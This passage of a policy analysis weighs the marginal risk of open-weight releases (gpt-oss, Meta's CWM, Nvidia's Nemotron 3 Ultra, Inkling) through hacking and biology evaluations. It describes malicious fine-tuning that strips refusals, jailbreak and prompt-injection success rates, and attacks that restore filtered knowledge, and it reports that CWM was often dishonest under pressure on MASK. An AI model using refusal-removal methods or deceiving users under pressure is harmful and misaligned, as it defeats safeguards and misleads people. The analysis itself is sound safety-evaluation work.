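The cyber training did little to improve the model's hacking. On professional-level hacking puzzles, the fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Browsing hardly helped because the model did not try it 74% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as stopping too soon or wasting time on slow commands.

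Wallace and colleagues also estimated what persistence could achieve. They modelled the percentage of puzzles that gpt-oss solves within $k$ attempts as

$$\text{pass@}k = 100\left(1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on one attempt and $\alpha$ reflects how far repeated attempts fail in the same way. If $\alpha$ is 1, the attempts are independent, and a model with a 5% chance per attempt would succeed within 12 attempts 46% of the time. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the figure falls to about 16%. By fitting the curve to the results for gpt-oss, they estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker could afford that when searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

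Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided, although four were easy. With hints, the study reports some success and the model card reports none. The unaided failures support OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss was below High in cyber. They don't show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than the Chinese models people could already download, because o3 was the only other model in the comparison.

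CAISI's tests fill part of this gap. On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models against four American ones, including gpt-oss, across 19 benchmarks. In December, CAISI set most of the same models beside Kimi K2 Thinking, which had come out in November. These are the scores, in per cent:

| Domain | Test | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 (closed) |
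|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CVE-Bench | 42.2 | 36.0 | 36.7 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cyber | Cybench | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 42.6 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| Science | GPQA | 71.2 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 82.3 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 |

gpt-oss trailed both DeepSeek models on every test in CAISI's table except the two cyber tests, where it beat both. On those two tests it led R1-0528, the only DeepSeek model of the two available when gpt-oss came out, by about 6 and 14 points. A developer who had looked only at general ability would have concluded that gpt-oss added nothing to what DeepSeek had already released, but it probably did add hacking ability.

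CAISI's table omits the original Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, so it cannot show that gpt-oss led every open model in August 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking, a later and stronger model than Kimi K2, still scored 9.5 points below gpt-oss on Cybench, so Kimi K2 was unlikely to be ahead on that benchmark. The table also gives no margins of error. Most plausibly, gpt-oss somewhat raised the hacking ability of open models, which had been too weak to complete even an easy network attack alone. The marginal risk would then be positive, though the absolute risk would be low.

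CAISI's evaluation barely tests OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not move the frontier in biology. The low GPQA score fits that claim, but GPQA is an exam-style test.

CAISI's September evaluation found that DeepSeek lagged behind American models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". The comparison used the best American model on each test, which was often a closed one. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models. That difference matters to a business choosing a model for its customers, but it should matter little to an attacker who can remove the refusals from gpt-oss.

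### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to examine malicious fine-tuning before the release. METR describes its part as deliberately narrow, and it did not judge the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should publish the weights. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that would improve the fine-tuning or the tests, were relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out in 14 business days. METR worked from an early draft with results for o4-mini, and OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss afterwards.

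METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests that OpenAI was using. A fault in ProtocolQA could therefore have decided whether a model counted as High. An earlier version did overestimate the models, and OpenAI corrected it and tested them all again. OpenAI also made these changes:

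- It added the training on faulty laboratory procedures, to prepare the model for tasks like those in ProtocolQA.
- It showed how scores changed when the model had more attempts.
- It stated what money, expertise and data it assumed an attacker would have.
- It reported results with the refusals removed, so that readers could tell a refusal from a lack of ability.

The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that includes test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had pre-registered thresholds internally for biology and chemistry, but it did not reveal the thresholds, its reasoning for them or how it had registered them. METR considers this request only partly met, so it counts 8 of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while OpenAI counted 9.

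By OpenAI's count, the reviewers made 22 recommendations in total, and it acted on 11. One of those it rejected was to calculate how far an open model could fill the gaps left by a closed model's refusals. OpenAI answered that the calculation would show little because closed models rarely refused its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones. That is a fair point about the tests, but one of the main ways an attacker might use an open model remains unmeasured.

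The review also excluded some plausible routes to harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains gpt-oss for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights, which others could develop further. OpenAI assumed an attacker with fewer resources than such a start-up.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. It says this did not change its conclusions. METR's discussion of the missing criteria for High originally mentioned differences between the draft and the published study, but OpenAI had METR remove that reference.

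### Whether a small addition makes a release safe

A small marginal risk means that withholding gpt-oss would have prevented little harm, but not that the release was safe. OpenAI also relied on its internal Safety Advisory Group's conclusion that gpt-oss-120b stayed below the High capability threshold after malicious fine-tuning. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, a newsletter post from the week of the release, Zvi Mowshowitz called these two tests the right rule for a company that insists on publishing weights, provided that failing either one would actually have stopped the release.

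The safety claim therefore depends mostly on the threshold for High, which OpenAI has not published. gpt-oss may have been only slightly below it. Wallace and colleagues argue that gpt-oss scored below o3 overall and that o3 was below High. But METR describes o3 as close to the threshold in biology, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on SecureBio's tests. Mowshowitz reports that one safety researcher saw a roughly 25% chance that people will, in hindsight, judge gpt-oss-120b to have been High. The same researcher was mostly satisfied with OpenAI's biology tests and thought the release made the world safer on balance.

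OpenAI had been more cautious less than three weeks earlier. The *ChatGPT agent* system card, from July 2025, states that the company treated that closed product as High in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The two decisions may well be consistent, since ChatGPT agent was a more capable system. However, OpenAI could tighten the safeguards on ChatGPT agent if its judgment proved wrong. It could not do so with gpt-oss, which was a good reason to require a wider safety margin before release.

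OpenAI also did not say how large an advance would have counted as substantial. Mowshowitz saw a potentially substantial jump in one of the biology charts, where OpenAI saw a small one. The figures are consistent with both readings. On TroubleshootingBench, the fully trained gpt-oss got about 40% more answers right than the best Chinese model but fell well short of the expert baseline.

The baseline also changed while OpenAI was testing. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with R1-0528, but Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through. OpenAI says these models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss no longer moved the frontier significantly. They made the most difference on tacit knowledge, where the fully trained gpt-oss led R1-0528 by 7 points but Kimi K2 by only about 1. Its leads on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench did not change, because R1-0528 was still the best Chinese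 model on both.

Özcan and colleagues object to this, arguing that OpenAI's approach may seem sensible but relies on a moving target and an internal framework, without external oversight. Their objection to the framework is the strongest of the three, since METR asked for the thresholds and did not get them. On oversight, they are right that nobody outside OpenAI could have stopped the release, though outside experts saw the method in advance and changed parts of it. The moving target is harder to fault, because a comparison made in August has to include the models available then, and leaving out Kimi K2 would have made the estimate of marginal risk wrong. But a company can get a low estimate by waiting for a competitor to release a more dangerous model, and can repeat this with each new model. Wallace and colleagues therefore say that developers should consider absolute risk too, so that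 open models do not reach High through a series of small increases.

OpenAI defends the comparison by arguing that most differences in the set-up favoured gpt-oss. Its model had extra training and better tools, so a Chinese model that still scored higher was probably more capable. This argument is sound for biology, but it can't support any claim about how gpt-oss compared with other open models in cyber, because OpenAI didn't test any of them there.

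Later releases also limit how much difference gpt-oss can have made. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Within three months, Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench. By June 2026 anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI rated on par in cyber capability with a closed model released that February. If gpt-oss gave attackers an advantage, it probably lasted months rather than years.

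This reasoning assumes that the Chinese developers would have progressed just as fast without gpt-oss, which Mowshowitz doubted. His main objection to the release was that gpt-oss shows its full reasoning, which Chinese companies could use to train their own models and to work out OpenAI's methods. If they did, the release would have raised the baseline itself, and no one could have seen this by comparing gpt-oss with the models that existed on 5 August. Mowshowitz was making a prediction, before anyone had had time to build on the weights.

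## Meta's Code World Model and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a copy of it to be as dangerous as possible. Meta and Nvidia did less testing on two models that were behind the best open models at release. Meta tested its Code World Model (CWM) without any such training and compared it with three open models. Nvidia compared Nemotron 3 Ultra with six Chinese models, but only on tests of general ability. Both releases probably added little to what attackers could already download, but the evidence is much stronger for CWM.

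### How Meta tested CWM

Meta released Code World Model (CWM), a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code, for research in autumn 2025. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the results of its safety tests. The report is dated May 2026, but the tests are older. The model's technical report, *CWM* (2025), already gives the same conclusion and names the same comparison models, so the baseline dates from about September 2025.

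Meta compared CWM with Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, which it chose as popular and capable models representative of the open models then available. Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's large coding model, is the only Chinese one. Meta left out DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which OpenAI had used in its biology tests shortly before. The omission doesn't weaken the case for release, because if CWM is no better than the best of the three models Meta tested, adding more models to the comparison wouldn't change that.

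Meta's policy on severe risks, the Frontier AI Framework, lists the outcomes that the tests are meant to warn of. The cyber outcomes are an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network and the automated discovery and exploitation of serious unknown flaws in popular software. The chemical and biological outcomes are helping people of low or moderate skill make medium-impact weapons and helping highly skilled people make high-impact biological weapons. The tests all measure skills that someone would need to bring about these outcomes, not the outcomes themselves.

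### The cyber results

Meta used a multiple-choice test of hazardous security knowledge (WMDP-Cyber) and three sets of hacking tasks. Each model had ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each task, and Meta counted the best. These are the scores, in per cent:

| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 63.6 | 69.0 | 61.4 | 70.5 |
| Cybench, puzzles solved | 25.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 17.5 |
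| Hack The Box, average share of steps completed | 41.0 | 53.7 | 41.9 | 54.2 |
| Native code exploitation, tasks solved | 8.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 8.3 |

CWM did not come first on any of these tests. The Hack The Box machines are practice targets for people learning to break into computers. Meta told the models what kinds of flaws were present and gave them the answer whenever they failed a step, yet no model took over any of the ten machines. The native code tasks are 12 private exercises in which the model mostly has to get its own code running on a remote system. Each model solved one or two, all of them easy.

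CWM and gpt-oss differ by only one puzzle out of 40 on Cybench. The low scores may also be partly due to Meta's set-up. CAISI measured gpt-oss at 49.5% on Cybench, nearly twice Meta's figure, even though Meta gave it ten attempts at each puzzle. The two testers may have used different tasks, tools and time limits. Meta gave the models only two basic tools, which it acknowledges may underestimate them, and noticed that gpt-oss sometimes offered general advice instead of attempting the puzzle. The scores are therefore poor evidence of what a skilled user could do with any of these models, though they are better evidence of the ranking if the set-up held CWM back no more than the others.

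### The chemical and biological results

The biology tests cover both knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. These are the scores for which Meta gives exact figures, in per cent:

| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 78.1 | 83.2 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| WMDP-Chem | 64.6 | 65.9 | 73.3 | 76.5 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7 | 38.5 | 47.4 | 41.8 |
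| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.2 | 33.2 | 48.1 | 39.4 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 23.8 | 25.7 | 40.7 | 27.3 |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, one correct answer | 69.5 | 71.1 | 76.5 | 71.8 |
| BioKnowledge Proxy, several correct answers | 28.7 | 35.2 | 42.2 | 40.7 |
| BioProtocol Proxy | 43.6 | 51.0 | 50.3 | 46.0 |

CWM had the lowest score on every test except BioLP-Bench, where models look for the mistake that would make a laboratory procedure fail. There it beat Qwen3-Coder by 5.2 points, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. CWM still did not extend what open models could do on this test, because gpt-oss was already available and scored higher.

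On six of the nine rows, the best comparison model leads CWM by enough that their intervals do not overlap. The intervals do overlap on the two BioKnowledge rows and BioProtocol. Meta built these tests with outside experts around harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms, so they are among the closest to weapons work. CWM still scored lowest on all three, but that ranking is less certain.

The evidence on chemistry is much thinner. The only chemistry test is WMDP-Chem, so Meta's conclusion about chemical weapons rests on 408 multiple-choice questions.

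Although CWM scored lowest in this group, it roughly matched the human experts on the molecular biology, pathogen and virology tests, where the experts scored 33%, 31% and 22% respectively. CWM's marginal risk in biology looks low largely because gpt-oss had already scored well above the experts on the same tests.

### Whether CWM met Meta's standard

Meta justified releasing Code World Model (CWM) by concluding that it "does not pose additional frontier risks beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem". In the same report, Meta made the weaker claim that the release is "unlikely to meaningfully increase risks" in cyber, chemistry or biology. It also placed CWM within the "moderate" risk level of its framework.

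The results support the weaker claim. Meta also took some care not to underrate CWM in biology. It tried six system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question) and reported the results of the best approach, which was to use none. Refusals cannot explain CWM's low biology scores, because it refused none of the chemical and biological questions for which Meta reports refusal rates. Test scores cannot establish the stronger claim, especially for chemistry.

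The main gap is that Meta did no malicious fine-tuning. It assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models, and said it intended to explore fine-tuning in future. That assumption is weak for an open model, since one expert could fine-tune it and share the result with everyone. The gap matters less for comparing CWM with other open models than for judging its absolute risk, because an attacker able to fine-tune CWM could also fine-tune gpt-oss or Qwen3-Coder, which mostly start from higher scores. CWM could overtake them only if it gained more from the extra training. This is most plausible in cyber, because CWM specialises in code and its Cybench score was already close to the best.

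Meta also ran MASK, a test of unwanted behaviour that uses 1,000 scenarios to pressure a model to contradict what it knows. Counting only the cases where the model's knowledge was clear, CWM's final answers were honest 44.8% of the time, compared with 48.4% for Qwen3-Coder, 49.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and 87.3% for gpt-oss. A system prompt that told CWM to reason through the conflict raised its score by about 12 points. Meta also tested for power-seeking and resistance to correction but did not publish the results because it considered the research too immature. These behaviours matter to people who rely on the model, but they reveal little about how much it would help an attacker.

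### What Nvidia published about Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June 2026. It has 550 billion parameters and is designed for agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with tools. In the model card, Nvidia (2026) recommends running it on at least four of its newer data-centre chips or eight older H100s, so most people would have to rent the hardware.

Neither the model card nor the main text of the technical report, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), gives results from a test of hacking ability or of help with biological or chemical weapons. The comparison with Chinese models is extensive, but it covers general ability. Nvidia ran DeepSeek V4-Pro and V4-Flash, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.7 under the same settings as its own model. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

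| Test | Skill | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Best Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tasks on a command line | 56.4 | 67.2 (Kimi K2.6) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 71.9 | 74.0 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competitive programming | 89.0 | 92.5 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| GPQA | Science questions | 87.0 | 91.0 (Kimi K2.6) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Expert-level questions | 26.7 | 37.7 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

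Nemotron came first on only two of Nvidia's measures, one testing retrieval from very long texts and the other rewarding models for admitting ignorance instead of inventing an answer. Independent rankings show a similar result. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis placed Nemotron first among American open models but below DeepSeek V4-Pro and the newly released GLM-5.2.

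The safety work Nvidia describes in the technical report is training. Nvidia used about 135,000 examples in seven languages to teach the model safe responses, and trained it to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the documents an agent reads. Both protect ordinary users, but an attacker with the weights can undo the training on safe responses and has no reason to care about the training on hidden instructions. Nvidia also published the base model, which predates this safety training, along with training data and recipes, so a competent team could repeat the later training without the safety examples. In the model card, Nvidia advises users not to bypass the model's guardrails without a similar replacement, asks developers to address "unforeseen product misuse", and refers them to separate subcards on safety.

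Outside researchers have tested Nemotron's safeguards alongside those of Chinese models. In *EvoSafeHarness* (2026), direct attacks on undefended agents succeeded 70.5% of the time with Nemotron and 71.4% with Kimi K2.5. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) ranked Nemotron between the two Chinese models in resistance to attacks that adapt to a model's answers. Companies deploying agents need these results, but neither study measures how capable the model would be if someone used it to cause harm.

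### What general benchmarks can and cannot show

The general scores are some evidence that Nemotron added little cyber capability. Breaking into a system involves using a command line and understanding other people's code. Nemotron trailed at least one Chinese model on both Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, which test these skills. A model that is worse at them is less likely to be the best at hacking.

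But gpt-oss is a counterexample, because it trailed DeepSeek's models in general ability and beat them in cyber. A developer's choice of training data can produce such a reversal. Nvidia lists in-house material on malicious code and agent security among Nemotron's training data, along with several chemistry datasets. Nvidia doesn't explain in the model card whether the security material taught the model to recognise attacks, refuse them or carry them out. None of this shows that Nemotron is unusually good at hacking or chemistry, but a low average score can't rule it out.

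For biology, the general scores are even less informative, because none of them measures the laboratory troubleshooting in which gpt-oss had its clearest lead.

### Untested is different from shown to be low

A comparison can end in three ways, depending on the gap between the models and the uncertainty around it. Let $d$ be the new model's score minus that of the best existing open model on a relevant test, $e$ the margin of error of that difference, and $m$ the largest advantage that someone deciding on the release would accept. The test shows that the addition is small if

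$$d + e < m$$

On the virology test, CWM scored 23.8 ± 6.2 and gpt-oss 40.7 ± 8.3. If the two errors are independent, the margin of error on the 16.9-point difference is $\sqrt{6.2^2 + 8.3^2}$, or about 10.4, so CWM is at least 6.5 points behind across the range. CWM therefore passes on this test even if $m$ is zero.

The result is less clear if Qwen3-Coder is the only model in the baseline. CWM scored 1.9 points lower, but the margin is about 10.1, so CWM could be as much as 8.2 points better. Someone who would accept an advantage of 10 points could call the addition small, while someone who would accept only 5 would have to call the test inconclusive. Meta does not say how large an increase would have been meaningful, just as OpenAI did not define a substantial one. (A real decision would also have to translate points on a test into harm, which nobody has done for these tests.)

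The formula cannot be applied to Nemotron because there is no value for $d$. Nvidia's general benchmarks make it reasonable to guess that the marginal risk was low. The lack of test results is not evidence of safety, and it would be evidence of danger only if Nvidia had run the tests and withheld bad results.

### Nvidia's December 2026 announcement

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced the Nemotron 4 family, starting with Nemotron 4 Super in early 2027. According to the summary of the announcement, the models will be fast and accurate at coding and office work. The summary includes no dangerous-capability results. Nvidia also introduced Model Risk Bench, a framework businesses can use to assess and address the risks of the models they use. Such a framework could include tests of hacking or biology, but its existence does not show how any Nemotron model would score.

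Two other Nvidia projects make domain-specific testing more important. Nvidia says it is building Nemotron 4 with data and expertise from a coalition that now includes cybersecurity partners. If this improves the model's security skills, its hacking ability could rise faster than its general scores. Nvidia is also offering CodonFM 5B, an open biology model for designing treatments. The right baseline for CodonFM is other biological design tools, so comparing it with Kimi or DeepSeek chat models would show little about what it adds.

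Nvidia could produce much of the missing evidence for Nemotron 4 Super before release. It has already run six Chinese models on dozens of general tests under matched settings. Adding Cybench and BioLP-Bench, which are both public, to that comparison would produce evidence like Meta's for CWM, with a much stronger set of Chinese models in the baseline.

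## Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling, 2026

Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released the weights of Inkling on 15 July 2026, six weeks after Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra. It released the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. Both models accept text, images and audio and produce text. On 31 July, the company published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which defended the releases almost entirely on marginal risk. Because neither model was among the most capable, the company mainly asked whether their weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open-weight models already posed.

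OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models, but it relied on a fixed danger threshold as well. Thinking Machines mentions no threshold, so its case for release depends on the comparison. It makes that case more directly than any other American developer, but neither the post nor the two model cards include scores for hacking or for help with weapons.

### What the company tested

The internal tests covered three areas:

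- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and hacking, where the company tested both what the models knew and whether they could put it to use
- misuse in general, including harmful requests to a model that is working with tools
- harmful prompts paired with harmless look-alikes, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio

In all three, Thinking Machines reports results "in line with other open-weight models". It does not name the CBRN and cyber tests or the models it used for comparison, so either Inkling model could still have outperformed all of them on one dangerous task.

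Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, for example in conversations about suicide or eating disorders. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Only FAR.AI tried to draw out CBRN and cyber capabilities, so it provides most of the outside support for the claim about those capabilities.

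Thinking Machines says the testers found no capability that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow and, where they tested safeguards, did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of other open models. Apollo Research's list of its own assessments, in *Scheming research*, includes key findings on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but did not include Inkling in September 2026.

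Thinking Machines also fine-tuned helpful-only variants of both models and ran them on its CBRN and cyber tests. It reports that they gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open models. This check was necessary, but the company calls it a study of worst-case capabilities while describing only the removal of refusals. OpenAI had also given gpt-oss extra training in biology, which raised its scores, so a skilled attacker could probably get more out of Inkling than these variants showed. The company describes no trials with people, so its statement about uplift is an inference from test scores.

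### The scores that are public

Willison (2026) remarked that Inkling's model card was much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI labs. The scores in Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) cover general ability and refusals. These are some of them, in per cent:

| Test | Inkling | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 87.2 | 86.7 | 91.1 | 89.5 | 88.8 |
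| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29.7 | 26.6 | 35.9 | 40.1 | 35.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 77.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 63.8 | 56.4 | 71.3 | 82.7 | 64.0 |
| FORTRESS (resisting hostile requests) | 78.0 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 36.0 |

Thinking Machines Lab compared Inkling with at least one Chinese model on 18 tests of ability. Inkling beat all the Chinese models on only one, IFBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions. It did best on FORTRESS, but an attacker can remove the refusals that earned it that score.

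GLM-5.2 had been available for a month and led Inkling by 19 points on Terminal-Bench, so Inkling was probably worse at hacking too. This is a guess, because general scores had predicted gpt-oss's hacking ability poorly. There is hardly any evidence for comparing the two models on biology, since the closest public score is GPQA.

### The argument step by step

The company's reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

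1. Neither Inkling model goes beyond what existing open-weight models can do in dangerous domains.
2. Neither meaningfully broadens access to dangerous capabilities, because models that are as strong or stronger in these domains are already downloadable.
3. Removing the refusals did not reveal substantially greater capability on the company's tests.
4. Defenders already face models at or above this level.
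5. Releasing the weights is therefore unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models pose.

Premises 1, 2 and 4 depend on Chinese releases, although the company doesn't mention China. Nemotron is the only non-Chinese open model that Inkling's card compares it with, and Inkling scored higher on 13 of the 14 ability tests with results for both. Without the Chinese models, Inkling would have been the strongest open model in the comparison, and the company would have needed a different argument. Premise 3 is about Inkling itself, but the company also judged that result against existing open models.

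Inkling also drew on a Chinese model more directly. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of training. This did not limit Inkling to Kimi K2.5's level, since it scored 12.5 points higher on Terminal-Bench.

The two releases also had different baselines. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which was better at hacking than GLM-5.2, 12 days after Inkling's release and three days before Inkling-Small's. The case for releasing Inkling therefore has to rest on GLM-5.2 and its contemporaries, while the case for Inkling-Small can also rest on K3. Thinking Machines Lab draws one conclusion for both without making this distinction.

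Premise 4 mostly repeats premise 2, because if attackers can download equally strong models, defenders already face them. It would be a separate reason if defenders had adapted to those models, for example by patching faster. The company offers no evidence that they have, and it lists how to measure such readiness among its open questions.

The conclusion is probably right for Inkling in cyber, given how far it trailed GLM-5.2 at command-line work. Outsiders can't check the conclusion for biology because Thinking Machines didn't publish its biology scores. OpenAI and Meta published theirs, so Thinking Machines could presumably have done the same without helping anyone build a weapon.

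### Images and audio, customisation and access

Thinking Machines accepts that a model can add risk without being the most capable. The company calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". It says it also considered whether Inkling's image and audio handling, customisability or accessibility could make harmful capabilities meaningfully easier to use.

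The image and audio test it describes checks whether the models handle harmful requests safely in those forms, not whether a photograph of a failed experiment, for instance, would let the model give better advice. Kimi K2.6 already scored higher than Inkling on all three image tests that both took, so Inkling probably added little there. The Inkling models may have added more in audio, where Inkling-Small scored 54.9% on the Audio MC test, compared with 30.4% for Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5, the only Chinese model with a score. But the Inkling models can't produce speech, so they can't imitate a voice, and a better understanding of recordings seems unlikely to help much with a weapon or a break-in.

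Customisation is Inkling's main selling point. The launch post, *Inkling* (2026), describes the model as "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed", but a good base for fine-tuning. In a demonstration, Thinking Machines Lab asked Inkling to fine-tune itself never to use the letter "e". Inkling wrote the training job, ran it on Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, and evaluated the result. A model that can do this could also reduce the skill someone needs to remove its refusals. The company can watch for such attempts on Tinker but not on a user's own machines. The helpful-only variants show how capable Inkling is without refusals, but not how easily a novice could remove them. GLM-5.2 is better at coding and could presumably do the same job, which limits how much Inkling adds to the risk.

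Access matters most for Inkling-Small. A compressed version of Inkling needs at least four of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight H200s, whereas Inkling-Small needs one B300 or two H200s. For someone with only that much hardware, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 may be out of reach, and the right baseline is Chinese models of similar size. These are some of the scores from Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), in per cent:

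| Test | Inkling-Small | DeepSeek V4-Flash | MiMo V2.5 | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, in billions | 276 | 284 | 310 | 230 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 80.2 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 79.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 64.7 | 61.8 | 63.7 | 55.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.5 | 89.4 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

Inkling-Small came first on all three tests, but by a point or less, so models of comparable general ability were already available at this size, as premise 2 requires. Unlike Inkling's, its general scores don't suggest that the American model is the weaker one, so the missing cyber and biology scores matter more for Inkling-Small.

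### Staged release

Thinking Machines proposes widening access to future models in stages, moving to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. A limited group would first use the model through a hosted service, so that defenders could find and patch weaknesses. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations this kind of early access to Mythos Preview. The next stage would be monitored access for the public, which would reveal how people try to misuse the model. Thinking Machines would release the weights last, if at all.

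The company would place hosted fine-tuning, which it sells through Tinker, between ordinary hosted access and releasing the weights. Users could retrain the model on their own data, while the provider could still monitor them and revoke access. Vetted defenders could use this to build tools. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. The company concedes that hosted fine-tuning allows more misuse than ordinary hosted access, though less than releasing the weights.

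The company acknowledges that each step of the staged release gives access to more people who might misuse the model, but that if the steps take too long, newer models will make what defenders learn obsolete. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify a step or what should halt the process, and has promised a more detailed framework.

Inkling skipped most of these stages because its weights were available on launch day. The company applied the plan to Inkling's successor. In *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), dated 5 November, it offered the model only through Tinker and said it intended to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing. A week may be enough to finish the tests, but it gives defenders little time to act on what they learn. The company also announced the timing before the results were in, which makes a delay more awkward.

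Inkling's successor, Inkling 2 Small, has less room for error than Inkling did. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), it would become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were released. It scored 72.1% on DeepSWE, a coding test, ahead of Kimi K3 at 68.5% and behind DeepSeek V4.1-Flash at 77.0%. Thinking Machines Lab had written in July that it would have to change its approach to safety as its models neared the frontier.

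### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Thinking Machines also hopes to separate dangerous capabilities from general intelligence. It reasons that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific findings, such as protocols and reagents, that a model learns from particular documents. A developer might be able to leave those documents out of the training data without harming ordinary use.

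O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without such documents. Their filter first searched each document for words linked to biological threats, and let more than 91% of the training data through. In one version, they discarded all the flagged documents. In another, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents intended for the last phase of training and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

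The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology when they could not compare the answer options, and they lost no measurable ability in other areas. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training.

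That attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which might cost a hundred dollars to rent. That is far less than OpenAI had assumed an attacker would spend on gpt-oss, so the study does not show that filtering would stop a well-funded group. The filtered models could also answer the questions when given a passage that contained the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful material, helped with this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. (O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much.)

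It is unclear how well the results carry over to a model like Inkling, which is about 140 times larger. Thinking Machines admits that a capable model might work out what the filter removed. The questions also tested knowledge, not laboratory troubleshooting. Cyber skills look even harder to remove by filtering, since Moonshot left hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and reported only a modest loss of skill.

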